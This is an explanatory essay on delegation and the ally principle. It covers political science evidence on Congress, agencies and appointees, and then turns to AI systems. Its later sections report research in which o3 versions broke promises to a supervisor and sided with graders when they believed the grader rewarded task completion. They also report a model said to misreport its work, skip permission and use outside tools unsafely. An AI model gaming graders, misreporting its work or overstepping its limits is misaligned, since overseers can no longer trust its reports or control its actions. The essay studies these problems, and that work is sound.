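Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, studied 257 important laws that the US Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. Using summaries from *Congressional Quarterly*, they counted the main provisions of each law and the share, r, that let the executive branch make policy choices. They also checked for 14 kinds of constraint, such as spending limits, expiry dates and compulsory public hearings. If f is the share of the 14 that a law contains, its discretion score is

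r(1 − f)

A law that delegates in 12 of its 40 provisions and contains seven of the constraints scores 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws, many of them about taxes, social security or the minimum wage, scored zero.

Under divided government, when no single party held the presidency and both chambers, the score was 0.04 lower, which is more than a fifth of the average score. This estimate adjusts for the complexity of the subject and for committees whose views were unusual within the majority party. The score also varied with the balance of seats, and was about 0.035 lower if the president's party held 45% of the seats instead of 55%.

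Congress thus gave less discretion to presidents it was likely to disagree with, but this may reflect a general move towards tighter drafting over time. Discretion was high in the 1960s, when Democrats controlled both branches for eight years, and low in the 1980s, when control was divided. The reported regressions include no time trend, so they may attribute the effect of that move to party conflict. Jimmy Carter's Congresses, which his own party controlled, gave less discretion than the pattern predicts. The 257 laws also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 23 Congresses and party control could change only from one Congress to the next. Lavertu (2013) reanalysed the data for 247 laws and found that public attention to an issue predicted delegation more robustly.

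Epstein and O'Halloran's book of the same year, *Delegating Powers*, adds tests that bear more directly on the choice of agent. One tests whether Congress gives power to officials further from the president's direct control when government is divided. But this test compares types of office, and a legislature can prefer an independent commission without knowing who will sit on it.

Evidence from the American states is less consistent. In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan examined state laws on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They took more detail in a law to mean less discretion for officials. They concluded that conflict between the legislature and the executive leads to more detailed laws, and their case study of Michigan supported this.

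Jo doubts that Huber and Shipan's statistics for 1995–96 establish this. The estimated effect of party control is the sum of two coefficients, one of which depends on how well a state pays its legislators. Huber and Shipan added the two without reporting the correlation between the coefficients' errors. Suppose the coefficients add up to 3 and each has a standard error of 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the sum has a standard error of 1.4 and is statistically different from zero. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error is 1.9 and the result could be due to chance.

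Volden (2002), in *Delegating Power to Bureaucracies*, studied when state legislatures gave agencies advisory and policymaking powers over Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a welfare programme, between 1935 and 1996. He found no general association between delegation and unified government. Legislatures delegated to resolve uncertainty, especially when they had little information of their own. Party control did affect the procedures they attached to delegated powers and the powers of appointment they granted, so disagreement may have changed the terms of delegation but not how often legislatures delegated.

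Palus and Yackee used four decades of surveys, with responses from 6,000 heads of state agencies, and found that these officials reported less discretion when they belonged to the same party as the elected politicians. This contradicts the version of the ally principle that concerns discretion. Palus and Yackee suggest that officials feel more pressure to conform when they serve politicians of their own party. But officials who feel this pressure may still have wide legal powers. Epstein and O'Halloran's index measures those powers, whereas the surveys measure how free officials feel.

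Officials can also gain freedom that nobody meant to give them. Boushey and McGrath (2016) found that state agencies issued more rules, on a wider range of subjects, under divided government. The increase was largest where the legislature could not veto regulations. Politicians who disagree find it hard to unite against an agency, so it can make more use of powers it already has.

### Why the results conflict

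Epstein and O'Halloran's prediction assumes that party is a fair proxy for preferences and that the president controls agencies through appointments, but neither assumption always holds. Suppose a legislature follows Holmström's rule exactly, giving closer officials a range of decisions 0.8 wide and more distant ones a range of 0.6. If party identifies the closer official correctly three times out of four, a researcher who sorts officials by party will find an average difference of only 0.1. If it does so only 60% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.04. A weak or missing effect of party is therefore poor evidence that politicians ignore preferences.

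Delegation also depends on who receives the power. *Divided Government, Delegation, and Civil Service Reform* (Ash, Morelli and Vannoni, 2020) presents a model in which the parties that control a state's two legislative chambers give power to the governor only under unified government, but delegate to the bureaucracy under different conditions. A study that counts both as "delegation to the executive" could find that divided government has a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on the mix of laws in its sample.

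Old laws are another complication. In a separate formal model, also published in 2002, Volden argued that a legislature may be unable to take back a power once government becomes divided, because the executive can veto the attempt. Discretion then reflects the politics of the year the power was granted as well as current disagreement. The samples may also leave out the most informative laws, since a legislature that distrusts the executive can decline to legislate at all. This is less of a worry for Epstein and O'Halloran, whose sample builds on David Mayhew's finding that Congress passes about as many important laws under divided as under unified government.

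Under divided government, Congress faces a president whom voters chose. The president nominates the heads of agencies, and Congress decides only how much discretion the law gives them. Even a perfect measure of preferences would therefore not show whom Congress would appoint.

### Appointees and career officials

US presidents choose people of their own party when they are free to. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The party membership of political appointees changed with each new administration, but that of career civil servants did not. The ally principle predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because presidents owe jobs to their supporters and because many people would refuse to work for a president they had opposed.

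It is harder to establish whether such appointees serve presidents better. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career officials. He measured performance with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which George W. Bush's budget office used to score programmes from 0 to 100. Half the score depended on results and the rest on purpose, planning and management. The office graded 616 programmes in the first three rounds. About three quarters of their 242 managers were appointees and the rest were career officials, according to a newspaper report quoted by Good Authority, a political science site.

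Programmes run by appointees scored systematically lower than those run by career managers. The appointees had more education, more varied careers and more experience of managing businesses or charities, but none of these were associated with higher scores. Career managers had worked longer in the agencies they ran and stayed longer in their posts, and both were associated with higher scores.

These results show what a president may give up by choosing an ally who knows the agency less well. The choice could still be right, because PART scores don't measure most of what the president gains from the ally's loyalty. Under the earlier formula for weighing bias against ignorance, either candidate could be the better choice.

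Suppose an appointee has a bias of 0.05 and learns the state 70% of the time, while a career official learns it 90% of the time. If the career official's bias is 0.2, the president's expected loss is 0.048 with the official and 0.028 with the appointee, so she should choose the appointee despite his lower competence. If the official's bias is only 0.1, her expected loss with him falls to 0.018, and she should choose him instead. Lewis's data offer some evidence on how much each kind of manager knows, but they don't measure bias.

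The gap in scores may also have other causes. A web appendix to *Testing Pendleton's Premise* discusses missing data and the possibilities that programme performance affects who gets appointed and that appointees want their programmes to fail. If a president who dislikes a programme appoints someone to let it decline, a low score is a success by her standards. Patronage could also explain the gap, since a campaign worker rewarded with a senior post may be neither competent nor especially close to the president on policy. But favouritism in the scoring towards the president's own people cannot explain it, because that would have raised the appointees' scores.

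Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006), in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*, used a more objective measure, comparing state governments' revenue forecasts with actual revenue between 1987 and 2002. The average error was 7.1%. They expected political appointees to forecast too much revenue, because an optimistic forecast makes room for tax cuts or new spending, and career staff to forecast too little, because they get the blame for a shortfall.

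The average error was 6.3% where politicians chose the budget director and the civil service chose the staff on merit, compared with 7.5% under all other arrangements. It was 4.4% under the reverse combination, where a department head chose the director and the staff could come from outside the civil service, compared with 7.2% elsewhere. Mixed agencies were also generally more accurate in the regressions than uniformly political or uniformly independent ones.

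This is the best field evidence for choosing an agent whose bias offsets someone else's. It does not show that governors gained, since a governor planning a tax cut may prefer an optimistic forecast. The 4.4% figure comes from few cases, because department heads chose the budget director in only 6% of observations. States also seldom changed their hiring rules, so the comparison is mostly between states, which may forecast well or badly for other reasons. Krause and colleagues adjusted for many of these reasons, including dependence on sales taxes and the size of budget reserves, and found largely the same pattern when they left out Alaska or Texas, which had extreme errors.

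Federal forecasts fit the theory less well. Lewis cites studies that found no difference in accuracy between agencies of different design in forecasts for the current year. The Office of Management and Budget, the more political agency, was more optimistic than the Social Security Administration about some later years, but its optimism did not vary with the degree of politicisation.

### Whether disagreement makes officials work harder

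Several arguments for choosing a non-ally predict that he will work harder or investigate more. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found the opposite among officials who manage federal contracts. Cost overruns on an official's contracts were about 8% higher when his party was out of power. They compared the same officials under presidents of both parties, so the difference cannot be due to one party attracting better managers. They attribute it to morale, since officials care less about an organisation's mission when they disagree with its leaders.

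Party registration is a more direct measure of an official's politics than control of the legislature, but it is a poor guide to what he wants from a particular contract. A new president may also change which contracts the government signs. And these officials were buying things for someone else, with no policy of their own to argue for. The result therefore counts against the idea that disagreement itself motivates people, but not against Che and Kartik's model, in which an adviser works because he hopes to change the principal's mind.

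Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2012), in *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort*, studied officials who had someone to persuade. The Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) required agencies to document every claim they made for their programmes, and a good programme could score badly if its managers put too little work into the review. In a survey of federal executives in 2007 and 2008, 1,000 respondents said their agencies had been through a PART review. Those in liberal agencies were more likely than those in conservative agencies to say their agency as a whole had put a lot of effort into it, whatever their own politics and whether or not they thought a bad score would cost them money.

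Lavertu and colleagues had predicted this, because the budget office could see how much work each agency did and an agency facing a sceptical president had more need to prove itself. They contrast these agencies with the Defense Department, which put little effort into Bill Clinton's management reforms, partly because its staff distrusted him. Disagreement may therefore raise an agent's effort if the principal is watching, and lower it otherwise.

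Part of the difference arose because liberal agencies were smaller, had more programmes under review and ran more regulatory programmes, whose reviews took more work. The budget office may also have demanded more evidence from them. The extra work was not necessarily useful to the president. Officials were defending existing programmes, whereas the agents in the models investigate an open question before a decision. The survey is still one of the closest field tests of whether agents whose preferences differ from their principal's gather more information, but it leaves the question largely open.

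More recent work on patronage suggests that closeness can help for reasons other than shared aims. Guillermo Toral (2024), in *How Patronage Delivers*, combined two natural experiments with surveys and interviews in Brazilian municipalities. He argues that political appointees can sometimes provide better public services because the politicians who chose them trust them, watch them more closely and can more easily reward or punish them. If so, a mayor might gain from appointing an ally over a stranger who wanted exactly the same policies. The ally principle leaves out this advantage because it compares agents who differ only in their preferences.

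### Managers and the people they hire

Company executives also choose people who think as they do. Ulrike Malmendier, Vincenzo Pezone and Hui Zheng (2023), in *Managerial Duties and Managerial Biases*, identified overconfident executives by how long they held stock options they could profitably have exercised. Overconfident chief executives tended to appoint overconfident finance chiefs, whose overconfidence affected how the company raised money.

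This fits the ally principle as a description of behaviour, though the executives are alike in their beliefs rather than their aims. The pattern could also arise if a company's board likes confident people and influences both appointments. The similarity may harm shareholders, who are the principals of both executives, because a chief executive who hires someone equally overconfident gives up the protection that a more doubtful agent offered the minister in the food additive example.

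*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examines fifteen firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule its recommendations. Given similar applicants, managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If they had been overruling it because they noticed something in interviews that the test missed, their choices should have turned out well.

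*Optimally Biased Expertise* cites Hoffman, Kahn and Li's hiring study to support the conventional view that an agent's biased preferences harm the principal. It also cites evidence from Kennedy (2016) that principals consider conflicts of interest when they select an expert. The hiring data fit the conventional view, but Hoffman, Kahn and Li describe the managers as "biased or mistaken", and their results cannot fully separate the two. A manager who prefers applicants he likes has different aims from the firm, while one who wants lasting employees but overrates his own judgement shares its aims and has poor information. Giving managers less discretion could reduce turnover in either case, but replacing them with people who shared the firm's aims would help only in the first.

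## Choosing and training AI systems before giving them discretion

A firm that hands a decision to an AI system has much the same problem as the minister, except that she could only pick from a shortlist, while the people who train a system can try to give it the preferences they want. Researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what its users or developers intend. Under the ally principle, the firm should deploy the best-aligned system, other things equal, but the available systems also differ in what they know and can do.

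### When an imperfectly aligned system is good enough

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to a system that knows more than she does but may not share her values. Their answer depends on whether she delegates every decision or only some.

Suppose the system shares her values exactly. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should let it decide any problem whatever only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that

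her expectation of X, given that the system expects X to be at least t, is at least t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. An underconfident system can pass this test. If a food additive is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and the system puts the probability of harm at 80% whenever it is harmful and 10% whenever it is safe, she never loses on average by delegating.

A system can share her values and know far more than she does, yet be too overconfident to decide everything for her. Suppose it always reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time. If allowing a safe additive gains 1 and allowing a harmful one loses 1, delegating gives her 0.4 on average, compared with 0 if she decides alone. But if a harmful additive loses 50, the system still allows every additive it thinks is safe, and each one loses her 4.1 on average, so she would do better to ban them all.

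If a person's values differ from an AI system's, she should delegate every decision to it only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. Herrmann and colleagues prove that whenever she would strictly prefer one action to another after learning the system's beliefs and values, the system must prefer it too. A single disagreement is enough to construct a decision she should not delegate. For example, a minister might have two plans that both leave a contaminant limit unchanged unless the harm is 0.5, in which case one sets the limit at 0.5 and the other at 0.58. An informed agent with a bias of 0.1 picks the second plan, but the minister would have done better to pick the first herself. If the agent could choose any limit on the scale, the same bias would cause her a loss of only 0.01.

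Few people need to delegate every conceivable problem, and a misaligned system may be good enough for a particular task. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. On her own, she would open it because the average value is 2. If she lets Bob decide, he can first look into another box, which shows him one of the two values that are not in hers. But opening her box gives him either 4 more than it gives her or 3 less, and she thinks these biases are equally likely.

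If Bob shared her values, he would leave the box closed after seeing the 8, because the average of −5 and 3 is negative. Her expected payoff would rise to 2.33. With a bias of 4, he opens the box whatever he sees, and with a bias of −3 he opens it only if he has seen the −5. Averaged over the two biases, delegating gives her 1.92, so she should keep the decision. (The score printed for Bob in the paper leaves out two of the twelve possible cases, but correcting it does not change the verdict.)

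The same rule gives her payoff for other biases:

| Bob's bias towards opening | Values after which he opens | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | −5, 3 or 8 | 2.00 |
| Between −1.5 and 1 | −5 or 3 | 2.33 |
| Between −5.5 and −1.5 | −5 only | 1.83 |

A moderate bias does Alice no harm, because it never changes what Bob does. She is also better off with a Bob whose bias is 4 than with one whose bias is −3, even though the second Bob's preferences are closer to hers. The earlier arguments for choosing the closer agent could not settle this case, because the two Bobs are biased in opposite directions.

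A capable system may also face different problems from its user's, because it can do things she can't. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. Suppose Alice can reach three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She gets one at random and can either open it or leave it shut for a payoff of 0, so she expects 0.67. Bob has the same values, beliefs and choice, but he can also reach boxes worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so he expects 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her 1.2 for each box.

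Wider reach can also make a bias more harmful. If Bob's two extra boxes each lost 3 on average and he had the bias of 4, he would open all five, and Alice would lose 1.13 per box.

These results assume that both people and AI systems maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks rarely do, but argue that this makes delegation harder to justify. They also suggest that a user could learn by trial and error when to delegate, which is practical only where mistakes have minor consequences.

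### Training on a different objective from the user's

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that even when a developer knows exactly what the user wants, training the system on that objective to make it an ally can produce a worse system by the user's own standard.

They studied classifiers, which sort images into categories. Suppose a hospital thinks that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often train the classifier by penalising missed cases 99 times as heavily as false alarms. They could instead train it with equal penalties, so that it learns to report accurate probabilities, and apply the hospital's weights afterwards. If the classifier then reports a 2% chance of pneumonia, the hospital multiplies the odds by 99, gets a weighted probability of 67%, and treats the patient as a likely case.

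Autor and colleagues tried both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In each test, one category had 99 times the weight of any other, and they trained five classifiers with each method. The table gives the averages for two measures, both of which use the 99-to-1 weights. The loss measures errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. The value of the final classifications counts correct answers, so higher is better.

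| Category with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Value, weights in training | Value, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
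| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the user's weights after training gave a lower loss every time than training on them, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. The final classifications improved less, and those for two of the chest conditions did not improve at all, because a better probability changes the classification only if it crosses the hospital's threshold. Training on the weights was still significantly better than ignoring them.

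Autor and colleagues suggest this happens because a classifier has to learn what an image shows as well as choose an answer, and the training objective affects both. Heavy weights give it the right incentive when choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report is 0.99 when the true probability is 0.5 and still 0.96 when it is 0.2, so telling these cases apart hardly matters. Suppose a feature of an image would move the probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. By their formulas for two categories, learning to recognise that feature cuts the expected loss by 28% with equal weights but by only 15% with weights of 99 to 1.

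The effect reverses when a category is rare enough. Pneumonia appeared in 0.3% of the training X-rays. If a feature moved the probability of pneumonia to either 3% or 0.03%, recognising it would cut the loss by about 28% under equal penalties and 54% under the weighted ones. The experiments therefore support the finding that weighted training did worse more strongly than they support the explanation for it.

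Like the minister who gained from an agent less certain than herself, the hospital gets better information from a learner whose objective differs somewhat from its own. But the minister had to accept her agent's decisions, whereas the hospital applies its own weights to the classifier's probabilities, so the final decisions follow the hospital's preferences. This is closer to Bubb and Warren's arrangement, in which an enthusiast searches for pollutants and a reviewer close to the president sets the rule.

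It is hard to separate an official's knowledge from his judgement this neatly, and it may be hard with many AI systems too. Autor and colleagues studied single classifications, but when a system carries out a long task on its own, its user may have no probabilities to adjust before it acts.

### A biased system that keeps people working

An AI system can also affect how hard the people around it work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to a firm with both a human employee and an AI system. Suppose they are choosing whom to hire. The system identifies the best applicant for the firm with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. A manager learns about the applicants with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2, but he has a favourite of his own. If the best applicant is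 worth 1 to the firm and the manager's favourite is worth α, the firm expects

E + (1 − E)eα if the system decides

eα + (1 − e)E if the manager decides

The manager or the AI system, whichever has authority, accepts the other's suggestion after finding nothing. Athey and colleagues therefore describe the manager as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel": he investigates less when the system is more reliable, because his own work is less likely to matter.

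Suppose the manager's favourite is worth 0.8 to him and 0.9 to the firm, and the firm's best applicant is worth 90% as much to the manager as his favourite. The system succeeds half the time. In the last row of the table, the firm uses a biased system instead. When this system succeeds, it recommends someone worth 0.8 to the firm but only a tenth as much to the manager as his favourite.

| Arrangement | Chance that the manager learns about the applicants | Firm's expected payoff |
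|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| System decides | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Manager decides, with the system as a fallback | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Manager decides, with the biased system as a fallback | 0.76 | 0.78 |

With these numbers, the firm would rather have no system than an unbiased one that succeeds less than about 61% of the time. The biased system, which Athey and colleagues call an antagonistic AI, helps because the manager dislikes its recommendations and works to avoid needing them. They also describe cases in which the firm should let the system decide but make it less reliable than it could be.

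The manager, not the biased system, has discretion here, and the firm would still gain if he shared its aims. The bias also has to be slightly bad for the firm and very bad for the manager. If he valued the system's recommendations more than 40% as much as his favourite applicant, the firm would be better off with no system. A system that always found the best applicant should make the decision itself, which would give the firm a payoff of 1. Athey and colleagues offer no data on whether real managers work harder when they dislike a system's recommendations.

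### Loyal systems that meet each other

So far each system has acted for one principal, with no other systems to deal with. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several people who each delegate to their own system. In its opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

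Suppose each car has exactly the same preferences as its passenger. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different roads, the passengers would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. The passengers as a group therefore do worse than they could, even though each car is a perfect ally and makes no mistakes.

The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose each of two shopping assistants can raise its owner's payoff by 0.01 by doing something that lowers the other owner's payoff by 1. Two loyal assistants will both do it, and each owner ends up with 0.01 instead of 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents can lose their principals almost the entire difference between the best and worst possible results.

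They therefore use separate measures for how well the agents work together and how well each serves its own principal. Their limit on the principals' total loss adds together terms for misalignment between principals and agents, individual mistakes and failures to cooperate. In simulations of small random games, they raised one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals gained from every improvement, but more from better alignment than from greater capability.

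A single passenger still has no reason to choose a less loyal car. If her car cared equally about both passengers while the other car stayed loyal, hers would take the beach road and she would get 2 instead of 3. If the other car cared about both, her loyal car would get her 6. Each passenger does best with an ally, but both would do better if every car had to weigh both passengers' interests and the cars took turns on the motorway. A rule for all cars could achieve this, but individual choice would not.

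### How much a developer can know about a system's aims

Sourbut and colleagues found in their simulations that alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, but they assumed an observer who could see the payoffs of both principals and agents. Developers can't observe an AI system's payoffs directly, so they have to infer its aims, largely from how it behaves in training and in tests.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why good behaviour during training is weak evidence that a model shares its developers' preferences. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model that wants what its developers want and one that wants the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. More training of the same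 kind won't separate them, because both score well.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty but its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though keeping the promise meant failing a coding task.

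They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depends much more than the early version's on what it thinks the grader wants. When it thinks the grader wants results, it breaks the promise more than twice as often as the early version. Yet a developer who looked only at the last column would choose the late version as the more honest of the two. Choosing the system that seems closest to its developers' wishes in tests could mean choosing the one that departs furthest from them elsewhere.

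The pattern also appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little. Telling a model what the grader prefers is a less reliable test, because some models recognised the set-up and sided with the user, thinking the evaluators would reward that.

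Højmark and colleagues' evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and they mostly used short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. The researchers also needed many attempts to get the method working, so if a new model showed no effect, they could not tell whether the model did not seek reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

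Ordinary tests do catch some differences between systems. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

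OpenAI weighed greater capability against worse alignment, as Alice did with Bob, and decided that the added capability did not justify the worse alignment. The model's readiness to use outside tools also gave its other faults more ways to do damage. The tests revealed these faults before release, but they could only reveal faults that the model displayed during testing.

### Building in a difference on purpose

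Several of the earlier arguments for choosing a non-ally are weaker for AI, because they relied on an agent who bears the effort of investigating and stops too soon. As Athey and colleagues note, an AI system has no significant effort costs beyond the fixed cost of developing it. A developer who wants more investigation can often pay for more computing time instead of using a bias to motivate the system.

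A better reason for a deliberate difference is that developers cannot set preferences exactly, and mistakes in one direction may do more harm than mistakes in the other. Suppose a developer is building Bob for Alice in the earlier example, where the box contains −5, 3 or 8. The developer can aim for any bias, but Bob's actual bias is equally likely to fall anywhere within 6 of the target. Alice's expected payoff is 1.93 if the developer aims for no bias and 2.07 if the developer aims for a bias of 4.5 towards opening, compared with 2 if she decides by herself. Aiming towards opening helps because an over-eager Bob opens the box every time, as Alice would have done without him, whereas an over-cautious Bob passes up good boxes.

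Software that acts on a user's behalf may do less harm by being too cautious than by being too bold, because an unnecessary request for permission wastes a minute, while an unauthorised action can do lasting harm. A developer could therefore reasonably aim for a system that asks more often than the user would ideally like. She needs to know which kind of mistake is worse, but not the system's exact disposition.

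She has to be right about that. If Bob's developer leaned the same distance the wrong way, aiming for a bias of −4.5, Alice's expected payoff would fall to 1.18. That is 0.75 less than she would get if the developer aimed for no bias, and the loss is more than five times what the correct lean would gain her. If the developer could miss by no more than 2, the best lean would be only 0.5 and would gain Alice 0.02. Better control over a system's preferences therefore weakens this argument for giving it preferences different from one's own.

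The arguments for a finely chosen bias look much weaker. Ball and Gao's scheme could fail if the principal misjudged the agent's bias by 0.004, and developers do not seem to have nearly that much precision. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, though presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted that. Højmark and colleagues also warn that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it what graders reward in a particular setting, without changing its goals. A developer who rewarded extra caution might get a system that is cautious only when it expects someone to check.

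Developers face this difficulty when making an ally too, but those who aim for a useful bias must also be right about which bias is useful. Where a system reports probabilities and a person or a fixed rule acts on them, as in the X-ray experiments, the user can avoid much of the problem by checking the probabilities against outcomes and changing her own weights, without retraining the system.
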